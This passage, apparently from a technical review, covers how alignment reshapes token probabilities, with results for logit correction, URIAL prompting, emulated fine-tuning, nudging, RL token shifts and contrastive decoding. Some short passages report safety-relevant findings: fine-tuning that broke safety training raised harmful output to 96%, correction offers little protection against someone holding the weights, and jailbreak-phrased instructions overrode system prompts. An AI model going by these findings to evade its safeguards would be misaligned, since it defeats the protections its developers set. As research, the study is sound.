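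The first tokens often decide whether a response becomes a refusal, a blunt answer or a worked solution, so matching their probabilities can change a score a great deal. The output matrix's closer match on early tokens also fits shallow safety alignment, the finding that safety training changes token probabilities mainly at the start of a response. But this doesn't show what the modified model would do if someone forced it past a refusal, because the rest of the response would depend on later token probabilities, which the output matrix matched less well.

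One mathematics problem shows that a good opening doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model ignored the quantities, added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output matrix, it opened with "To find the total cost" and calculated the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them incorrectly and answered $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694.

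The two totals differ by one digit. Given the aligned model's text up to that point, the base model's top choice was "8" where the aligned model chose "6". Raising the logit of "6" would have corrected the sum, just as raising Canberra's logit corrected the capital, but the output matrix has to get the right digit from the hidden state. Apparently the frozen layers had not computed the sum in a form that the new matrix could use. In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The modified model set out its steps neatly but answered 180 metres instead of 540, because it did not multiply by the three sessions a week. Orderly steps were enough for a problem about a ringing alarm, where the base model had produced a runaway series of additions and the modified model reached the right total of 22.

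### What the hidden state already holds

If a new output matrix can turn a base model's hidden states into refusals, the model's layers must already distinguish the harmful requests in AdvBench from mathematics problems. The model learned that distinction in pretraining, before any alignment training. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but refusal also depends on the earlier layers, because the matrix couldn't produce refusals for only the harmful requests if the hidden states didn't distinguish them.

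Output matrices can fail to use information that hidden states contain. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe on Pythia 6.9B could detect early in pretraining whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, before the model's output matrix expressed the difference. The information can also be present in the logits of a model that answers wrongly, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Suppose the logit for "no" is always 0, while the logit for "yes" is −1 when yes is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers "no", but adding 1.5 to the logit for "yes" makes every answer right. A constant shift can be enough when the logits already vary with the correct answer and only the threshold is wrong.

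To test how much the logits alone could supply, Chen and colleagues learned a linear map from the base model's highest logits to the difference between the aligned and base logits, so the correction no longer used the hidden state directly. In Llama 2 7B, this still eliminated harmful and toxic responses, but the TruthfulQA score was only 46%, compared with 66% for the new output matrix, and the mathematics score fell from 14.0% to 11.1%. At this size, truthfulness depended more on information in the hidden state that the highest logits did not contain. In the 13B model, however, the map trained on the 7B model raised truthfulness to 55%, as much as the 13B model's own new output matrix had, and raised the mathematics score to 16.8%.

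### Removing the aligned teacher

Like guidance from another model's logits, this correction requires a model that has already been aligned. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* avoided that requirement, at least for mathematics, by training a single vector, added to the last layer's output, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first token. Appending "To" to each prompt raised the unmodified model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector trained for Llama 3.1 8B favoured "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. A good opening therefore helped the model already trained heavily on mathematics much more than the general one.

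### Which tests the study covers

Chen and colleagues tested harmlessness only on ordinary prompts. The AdvBench questions ask for harmful help in plain words, and the training and test questions are written in the same style. A rule that refuses anything phrased like AdvBench would also have a 0% failure rate. The model's answers on GSM8K and TruthfulQA show that it didn't refuse everything, but the study didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even for plain requests, no failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

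The prompts for the other two properties were somewhat harder. GSM8K problems require several correct steps in a row, and TruthfulQA questions tend to elicit popular errors, although the model had trained on hundreds of questions from the same set. The study did not test honesty. Its measurements by token position cover the whole length of a response, but it did not check whether the model stayed harmless after a response began by complying with a harmful request.

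Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 7B on examples known to break its safety training, which raised its harm rate from 0% to 96%. Adding the logit-based correction brought the rate down to 8% and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by one percentage point. The URIAL prompt left the harm rate at 93%. The correction therefore still worked after fine-tuning had broken the model's safety training, which is useful to anyone who controls how the model runs. It offers little protection against someone who has the weights and can leave the correction out.

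### Newer models and two-sided tests

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since put far more work into post-training. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, tried a related change on three newer aligned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and recorded the final hidden states for each. From the differences they extracted a few directions, the columns of a matrix *V*, and rescaled the hidden state along them just before the output matrix:

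$$l' = W(I-\alpha VV^\top)h$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit is equivalent to changing *W*, and the correction varies with each prompt because it depends on *h*. The method uses no aligned teacher, although the models had already been through alignment.

The tests measured errors in both directions. One set contained harmless requests, which the model should answer, and unsafe ones, which it should refuse. In Qwen3 4B, the edit raised the share of harmless requests answered from 57.3% to 72.2%. Judging from the accuracy figures, the model still complied with about 30% of the unsafe requests, as before. A second set tested whether the model used an external tool only when it needed one. A probe on the final hidden state ranked a task that needed a tool above one that did not 94% of the time. The unedited Qwen3 4B nevertheless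 called a tool on 97.8% of the tasks that needed none, and the edit reduced this to 52.9%.

The third set tested whether models stayed truthful when users challenged a correct answer or hinted at a false one. The output edit raised accuracy from 37.8% to 47.1% in Qwen3 4B and from 42.7% to 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B. He and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights with DPO on the same pairs, which raised accuracy to 53.0% in Qwen and 61.0% in Llama. The trained weights did better than the output edit in all three models on this set, though by less than one point in Gemma 3 4B. On tool use, the output edit did better in all three.

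## Helpfulness: style, instructions and reasoning

A helpful answer has to follow the request, take a usable form and get the content right. Llama 2 with a new output matrix laid out its solutions neatly but still often reached the wrong total, so these aspects of helpfulness may depend on different parts of the model. Comparing a base model with its aligned version, token by token, shows in more detail what alignment changes.

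### Which tokens alignment changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. They called the position *unshifted* if the base model ranked that token first, *marginal* if second or third, and *shifted* if lower.

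On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. In the three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models compared, only about 5% to 8% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens often opened, linked or closed parts of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the start of "Remember", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all at unshifted positions. The base model could write the answer on its own once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

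The two models also agreed more as a response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's chosen token ranked, on average, among the base model's top five. Near the end of responses, the base model often gave the chosen token a probability close to 1.

These percentages measure agreement on text that the aligned model wrote. When the base model predicts "Chihuahua", the earlier tokens have already begun a direct answer. Without them, a base model may repeat the question or make up new ones. The percentages also weight every token equally, although many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost certain under either model. If 7% of positions in a 250-token response are shifted, the response contains 17 or 18 tokens that the base model would probably not have chosen, and one of them can turn an answer into a refusal.

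### Replacing training with examples

If alignment mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three questions with example answers. The answers are friendly, list their points and end with a short summary. When one question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, the assistant declines, sympathizes and suggests alternatives.

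GPT-4 scored the responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored their safety on 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, aligned | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B, aligned | 4.36 | 4.75 |
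| Llama 2 70B, question only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, aligned | 4.50 | 5.00 |

All three base models scored higher for helpfulness with URIAL than their aligned versions. Examples written in a plain style helped much less, so this judge's scores depended heavily on the examples' style. The open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for both, and for models that act as agents.

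URIAL did less well on harder tests and newer models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10. With URIAL, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 7.11, close to the 7.20 of its aligned version. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 against 8.74 for its aligned version, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 against 8.99 for OpenAI's March 2023 release of GPT-4.

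Most of the shortfall was in the follow-up answers, where Llama 3 70B scored 5.09 with URIAL and 8.51 when aligned. This is partly because URIAL's examples each stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned model's 7.73. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning with the same high-quality examples did about equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups.

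Zhao and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the examples to find out what the model takes from them. On first answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with the three URIAL examples. It scored 6.83 when they kept the example answers and deleted the questions. The score fell to 3.73, below the score with no examples, when they paired each question with an answer to a different kind of task, so that neither content nor style fitted. The examples therefore helped mainly by giving the model answers to imitate.

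### How much the sampling settings explain

The most direct evidence about decoding in this study came from a control in which Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral 7B without any examples, using the settings Lin and colleagues had used for URIAL. Those settings were temperature 0, which always takes the most likely token, and a penalty on repeated tokens. Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with URIAL. Temperature mattered most. At higher temperatures, the program more often draws tokens to which the base model gives a low probability, and the answer then has to continue from them.

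The aligned version of Mistral scored about the same at every setting. This suggests that alignment had, in part, concentrated probability on good continuations, so that even poorly chosen sampling settings gave good text. An operator can get some of this effect from a base model by lowering the temperature. This works for first answers to ordinary questions, where the base model's most likely continuation is often a reasonable answer.

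URIAL is a prompt, so it changes the model's hidden states as well as its logits. Its success shows that the base model can produce assistant-like answers with its existing weights, but not that changing the logits could produce them when the model is given only the question.

### What base models can already say

Alignment might still add content that no prompt can get from a base model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for such content in answers to open-ended questions. On controversial topics, the base Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. The aligned model's answers averaged 412 words and presented both sides much more often. Its answers to the same question were also more alike, which earlier studies had treated as a loss of diversity. But a single aligned answer often covered the useful points that the base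 model spread across several answers. Base answers that contained something the aligned answer left out tended to be unhelpful.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make base models reproduce the aligned answers through prompting. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the best prompts for Llama 2, the similarity between the aligned response and the closest of five base responses averaged 0.33 on general questions and 0.31 on controversial ones. The similarity between two responses from the aligned model averaged 0.34 and 0.36, respectively. Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment captures the useful part of what a base model can say but doesn't extend it.

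The comparison favours the base model because it sets the best of that model's five attempts against an average for the other model, and because the prompts behind these figures included a summary of the answer to be reproduced. The result is therefore good evidence of coverage, meaning that the base model can write such answers when given a rough outline of the content, but weaker evidence that it would produce the same content unaided. The models had at most 7 billion parameters. The questions had many acceptable answers, so the result provides little evidence about tasks with one correct result.

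### Adding a small model's alignment to a large one

Logit arithmetic can transfer the effect of alignment without a prompt. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined a large base model with two small models, one aligned and one not:

$$l = l_{\text{large base}} + \big(l_{\text{small aligned}} - l_{\text{small base}}\big)$$

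The part in brackets is the change that fine-tuning made to the small model's logits. After softmax, the formula multiplies each of the large model's token probabilities by the ratio of the small aligned model's probability to the small base model's, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The method, *emulated fine-tuning*, treats this ratio as a reward learned in fine-tuning. The method is approximate because it rescales at each token, while the exact version would rescale over whole responses.

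Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. He was born in Paris in 1955. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Small base | Small aligned | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 60% | 10.8% |
| Paris | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 35% | 75.7% |
| Beijing | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 13.5% |

The small aligned model is likely to answer with a place, as the user wants, but it gives the wrong city the highest probability. The large base model ranks the right city above the wrong one, but it is more likely to continue with a date. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios makes a place more likely than a date while keeping the right city ahead of the wrong one.

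The same arithmetic can also add a large model's fine-tuning change to a small base model. This lets researchers vary the scale of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. Mitchell and colleagues did so with Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, using 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a forum for simple explanations. They measured gains relative to the difference between the small and large aligned models' scores. Adding the small model's change to the large base model achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy and a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. Adding the large model's change to the small base model mainly raised helpfulness. Larger-scale pretraining therefore mostly improved factual accuracy, while larger-scale fine-tuning mostly improved how helpful the answers seemed.

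The helpfulness score measured perceived helpfulness, since it was GPT-4's estimate of the probability that a critical user would be satisfied. GPT-4 also counted the factual errors. It agreed with human annotators on whether a response contained any error in only 61% of 100 cases. The researchers carefully rechecked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so its counts are probably better than the annotators', but still rough. The broad division between facts and perceived helpfulness appeared across the model families, though the exact share is less certain.

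For most tokens, combining a small model's alignment with a large model's pretraining gave almost exactly the same behavior as the small aligned model alone. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the few tokens that changed strongly was part of the calorie figure. The large model's knowledge can therefore affect an answer through a few content tokens, just as alignment does through a few stylistic ones.

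Emulated fine-tuning can also adjust how strongly a model shows a property. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed their logit changes in different proportions. Giving helpfulness more weight made more responses harmful, but applying the mixed changes to a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training.

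### Supplying the tokens directly

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small aligned model more sparingly. A large base model writes the response until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold of 30% or 40%. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method works because the base model's top probability tends to be low where alignment would change the choice of token. In the tests that motivated the method, only about 11% of positions had a top probability below 50%, but these included over 80% of the positions where the aligned model's choice was outside the base model's top three.

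In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them are called back, and the task is to find how many were not. The base model Llama 2 70B immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. After the smaller aligned model supplied a friendly opening and later the words "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

| Percentage correct | GSM8K | Last letters | Average of 11 tasks |
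|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 10.0 | 1.3 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, aligned | 25.5 | 7.3 | 42.5 |
| The two combined | 46.2 | 38.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, aligned | 48.5 | 31.3 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 6.7 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, aligned | 63.8 | 4.7 | 55.7 |
| The two combined | 74.6 | 86.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, aligned | 85.4 | 82.0 | 74.4 |

In the last-letters task, a model must join together the final letters of several words. Neither Gemma model could do this alone, but together they solved 86% of the problems. The large model evidently had the skill, and the small one supplied an approach for using it. The base models scored low on all these tasks partly because they failed to follow a bare instruction, so some of the gains come from eliciting an ability they already had.

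On GSM8K, the combined Gemma 2 models still scored almost 11 points below the large aligned model, while the Llama 2 combination was about 2 points behind. Gemma 2 came out a year after Llama 2, and its fine-tuning may well have added more mathematical ability, which a 2-billion-parameter helper model could transfer only in part.

Fei and colleagues also tested proxy tuning, which uses the same logit formula as emulated fine-tuning. On samples of 200 questions per task with Gemma 2, proxy tuning averaged 61.2%, while their own method, which changes fewer tokens, averaged 70.9%. Proxy tuning may have done worse because it applies a noisy correction at every step, which sometimes spoiled the base model's confident choices when they were already good.

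### When instructions conflict

Instructions are harder to follow when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight aligned models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. A program could check which instruction each response had followed.

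Every model obeyed each instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 96% down to 10%, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. That model's share fell to 2% or less when the user's instruction was phrased like a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules.

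Nevertheless, a probe could predict which side would win before the model wrote anything. It used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and was 97% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Because some instructions nearly always win, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a classifier using only which instructions were involved, how they were worded and which came from the system. It reached 80%, so the 17-point difference is the better measure of what the hidden state added. Probes on two other models exceeded the same kind of baseline by 16 and 20 points.

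The outcome was much easier to read than to change. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses on four of the conflicts. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average gave 39.5%, while the individual probes gave between 11% and 26%.

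Even the averaged direction worked unevenly. In the conflicts between JSON and plain text and between past and present tense, it helped the system prompt win when the system prompt had one of the two instructions, but did almost nothing when it had the other. The direction may partly favour a particular format or tense, whoever asks for it, rather than the system prompt. The test instructions concerned only format, wording and style, so we can't tell whether conflicts over facts or safety work the same way.

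Changing the logits could probably settle some of these conflicts too. If the conflict is over whether to start with "Hello" or "Greetings", changing the probabilities for the first word is enough. Past tense is harder to enforce this way because it affects almost every verb, and a decoding-level change would have to recognize each one. In both cases, the program would need a rule for which instruction should win. The probe's success shows only that the model's internal state already indicated which one would win.

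### A few tokens that carry the reasoning

Competence at long tasks is a more demanding test. In newer models, much of it comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained in this way. One used SimpleRL, which keeps the trained model close to the base model. The other used DAPO, which allows larger changes and produced a much stronger model.

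They took the trained models' solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, and compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. It was close to zero at over 83% of positions with DAPO and over 98% with SimpleRL. On average, the differences were largest at the beginning of a solution and rose slightly again near the end, but individual solutions had large differences at positions throughout.

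The positions that barely changed were mostly numerals and operators. Those that changed a lot included ordinary function words, words that direct the reasoning, and fragments of equations. A fixed list of tokens could not identify the changed positions, because even "the", one of the most frequent words there, usually appeared at unchanged positions.

To test whether these few differences mattered, Meng and colleagues generated text using both models, giving them the same text at each step. They took the next token from the base model unless the divergence exceeded a threshold, in which case they took it from the trained model. They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

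| Exam and training | Base model alone | With trained model's tokens | Tokens changed | Trained model alone | With base model's tokens | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% | over 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% | under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
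| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% | over 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32% | under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

The counts exclude cases where both models drew the same token. When these are included, the trained model took over at 7.6% of positions for SimpleRL and 11.9% for DAPO on AIME 2024.

Accuracy rose gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more token changes per solution. The first few changes helped, which fits the earlier finding that adding "To" to the prompt gave a mathematics model much of the benefit of a trained vector. Later changes improved accuracy further, so a good opening alone did not produce the full gain. In the reverse experiment, the inserted tokens led the trained model away from correct solutions, even though they were mostly sensible and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

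Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, had a much broader effect. When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B this way, it differed from the base model at many more positions, over the whole length of its responses, and more often chose tokens that the base model had given very low probability. Part of the difference may be an unfamiliar way of writing, because the training examples came from a different model's reasoning. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.7% of their combined size, compared with 0.3% for reinforcement learning.

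### What the few tokens depend on

Reasoning ability seems to be largely, but perhaps not entirely, a matter of reweighting a few tokens. The base model wrote over 90% of the tokens in the mixed solutions. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, however, about 5% of these first choices had a probability below 1% under the base model. Promoting such unlikely tokens may matter, and it was more common in the stronger of the two trained models.

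But this requires knowing which tokens to choose. With three candidates at each of 38 positions, there are 3³⁸ combinations, or more than a billion billion. Many of them may lead to a correct solution, but the base model, using its own probabilities, reaches one only 8% of the time. In the experiment, the program had to run the trained model at every position, both to find where the two models disagreed and to get the tokens to use there. Nudging could use the base model's uncertainty to decide where to intervene, but it would miss some of DAPO's changes, because DAPO also overrode choices the base model was confident about.

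The trained model chose tokens using altered weights, and therefore its own hidden states. The retrained output matrix used only the base model's hidden states, and it recovered only part of alignment's gain in mathematics. The two results are compatible, because a gain can depend on a few tokens even if choosing them requires computation that the unmodified layers don't perform.

The two models may also fail for different reasons. Llama 2's mistake in the doughnut problem was in the addition. In Qwen2.5-32B, a newer and larger model, training left most numerals and operators alone and changed the words around them, which suggests that the base model could usually do the arithmetic once it had the right approach. Choosing a better approach can't make up for an inability to do the calculation. If a model can do the calculation but rarely chooses the right approach, a decoding-level change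 could in principle supply most of the gain, provided that some signal identifies the right choice at each step. Training a probe on the base model's hidden states to predict the trained model's substitutions would directly test whether the base model has this signal. If the probe succeeded on new problems, the signal would already be present, and reinforcement learning would mainly have taught the model to act on it.

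## Truthfulness: contrastive decoding and its later tests

A decoding method meant to improve truthfulness needs a signal at each step that separates true continuations from merely likely ones. *Contrastive decoding* is an attempt to get this signal by comparing the next-token probabilities of a strong predictor with those of a weaker one. A token that is much more likely under the strong predictor may reflect something that only that predictor has learned.

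### Subtracting a weaker model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large and a small model from the same family on the same text, for example OPT models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. They gave each possible next token the score

$$s(v)=\log P_{\text{strong}}(v)-\log P_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

and searched for the text with the highest total score. Neither model needs further training. Suppose there are three possible tokens:

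| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −1.50 |

The strong model gives A the highest probability, but the weak model gives A nearly the same probability, so A's ratio is close to 1. The strong model gives B four times the probability that the weak model does, so B gets the highest score.

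A ratio takes no account of how likely a token is to begin with. In one context, Li and colleagues found that the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a higher score than any sensible one. Its probability was about three in a billion under the strong model, but tens of thousands of times smaller still under the weak one. Easy choices cause the opposite error. After "unic", both models give the token that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and a bad continuation can beat it. To prevent both errors, they added a *plausibility cut-off*, which keeps only the tokens that satisfy

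$$P_{\text{strong}}(v)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_u P_{\text{strong}}(u)$$

With the paper's setting of α = 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the strong model's first choice. This cut-off removes "NetMessage" and leaves the completion of "unicorn" as the only candidate. In the three-token example the threshold is 0.05, so all three tokens pass. Alignment-Aware Decoding applies the same cut-off to its ratios.

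The method was meant to produce fluent and coherent text. For coherence, human raters chose its output 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling. Truthfulness is a different goal, and the arithmetic limits what the contrast can do for it. The difference between the scores of two tokens is

$$s(A)-s(B)=\log\frac{P_{\text{strong}}(A)}{P_{\text{strong}}(B)}-\log\frac{P_{\text{weak}}(A)}{P_{\text{weak}}(B)}$$

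Suppose the strong model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.3, while the weak model gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Both models favour the misconception two to one, so the two answers get the same contrastive score. In versions that add the contrast to the strong model's log-probabilities, the misconception stays ahead. If the weak model had learned neither answer and gave each of them 0.2, the misconception would score higher, because the strong model gives it a higher probability.

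### Contrasting layers of the same model

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the weaker prediction from an earlier layer of the same model. It multiplies that layer's hidden state by the output matrix to get the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there, then subtracts their logarithms from the final layer's log probabilities. It also uses the plausibility cut-off. DoLa reads hidden states but changes only the token probabilities, so it is a decoding method.

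The method assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually across the layers. In an illustration about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is a likely answer at every layer, but "Olympia" becomes likely only in the higher layers. Subtracting an earlier layer's prediction therefore favours "Olympia".

The most useful layer to subtract may differ from token to token, so DoLa chooses one at each step. It compares every second layer within a range covering a quarter to a half of the network, and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Chuang and colleagues chose the range for most tasks by testing a few options on held-out questions.

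They supported the assumption with an example in which LLaMA 7B had to name the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. Its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing until the last few layers, whereas its predictions for function words and words copied from the question settled in the middle layers. But late changes don't necessarily move towards the truth, because a model may depend on its later layers just as much to produce a wrong name.

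The original tests of DoLa used the first-generation LLaMA base models, released in 2023. On open-ended TruthfulQA, it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points, and it slowed generation by at most 8%.

| LLaMA model, without and with DoLa | True | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
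| 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

In the two larger models, much of the gain came from answering more often. The 33B model gained the most on the combined score, although its share of true answers fell by six points.

Contrastive decoding between two models had the opposite effect. With the 7B model as the weak predictor, the 33B model replied "I have no comment" to 62.7% of the questions. The prompt had suggested this reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model was better than the 7B model at following the prompt. If so, the contrast amplified a difference in instruction following rather than in factual knowledge.

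### What TruthfulQA measures

One of TruthfulQA's 817 questions about popular misconceptions is how long to wait before reporting a missing person. LLaMA 33B gave the common but false answer of 24 hours, but with DoLa it correctly answered that you can file a report immediately.

In the open-ended version, "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, a program adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in each listed answer and ranks the answers by the total. MC1 is the share of questions where the one true answer ranks first. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to the true answers when there are several, and MC3 measures how far the true answers outrank the false ones.

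A high TruthfulQA score shows that a model resists these particular misconceptions. It is weak evidence that the model recalls ordinary facts, which question sets such as TriviaQA cover, or stays accurate over a long text. FACTOR partly tests long-text accuracy by having a model pick the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. TruthfulQA also does not measure honesty, since it counts sincere errors as failures. Its multiple-choice scores show only that a model ranks a true answer above the listed false ones, not that it would write that answer.

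### Tests on more models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. They first corrected the scoring, because the original study had added up DoLa's log-ratios as if they were log-probabilities, without applying softmax. Unlike log-probabilities, log-ratios can be positive, so extra tokens can raise an answer's total, and the ranking then depends partly on the length of the answers. For LLaMA 7B, the correction reduced DoLa's MC2 score from 64% to 52%, compared with 41% without DoLa.

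For each model, they searched over four layer ranges and several cut-off values, and reported the best setting as measured by MC1 on TruthfulQA and by accuracy on FACTOR.

| Model, without and with DoLa | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 43% → 44% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% | 76% → 76% |
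| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 40% → 40% | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 54% → 54% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 56% → 56% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% | 82% → 82% |

Only the first LLaMA improved on all three measures. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR. The other eight models gained at most one point on any measure, and Qwen 2 72B lost 17 points on MC2.

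To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues applied the output matrix at every layer and tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Both stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. If an early layer gives both answers the same low probability, the second term in the formula for the difference between two scores is zero, and subtracting it does not change which answer ranks higher. The Seattle and Olympia example requires the wrong answer to become likely before the right one, which generally did not happen in these models.

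*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that DoLa raised MC1 from 31.5% to 36.8% in Gemma 7B and from 30.8% to 35.1% in Mistral 7B, where Da Silva and colleagues found no gain. Sakai and colleagues followed the original study's evaluation procedure, so the scoring may explain the conflicting Mistral results. It may not explain them fully, because correcting the scoring left the MC1 gain of LLaMA 7B unchanged.

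Sakai and colleagues also tried choosing the layer by its attention pattern instead of its token probabilities. In LLaMA 7B, the best of their three rules raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8%. In Mistral and Gemma, none of the rules moved any TruthfulQA score more than about half a point from DoLa's.

### Instruction-tuned models

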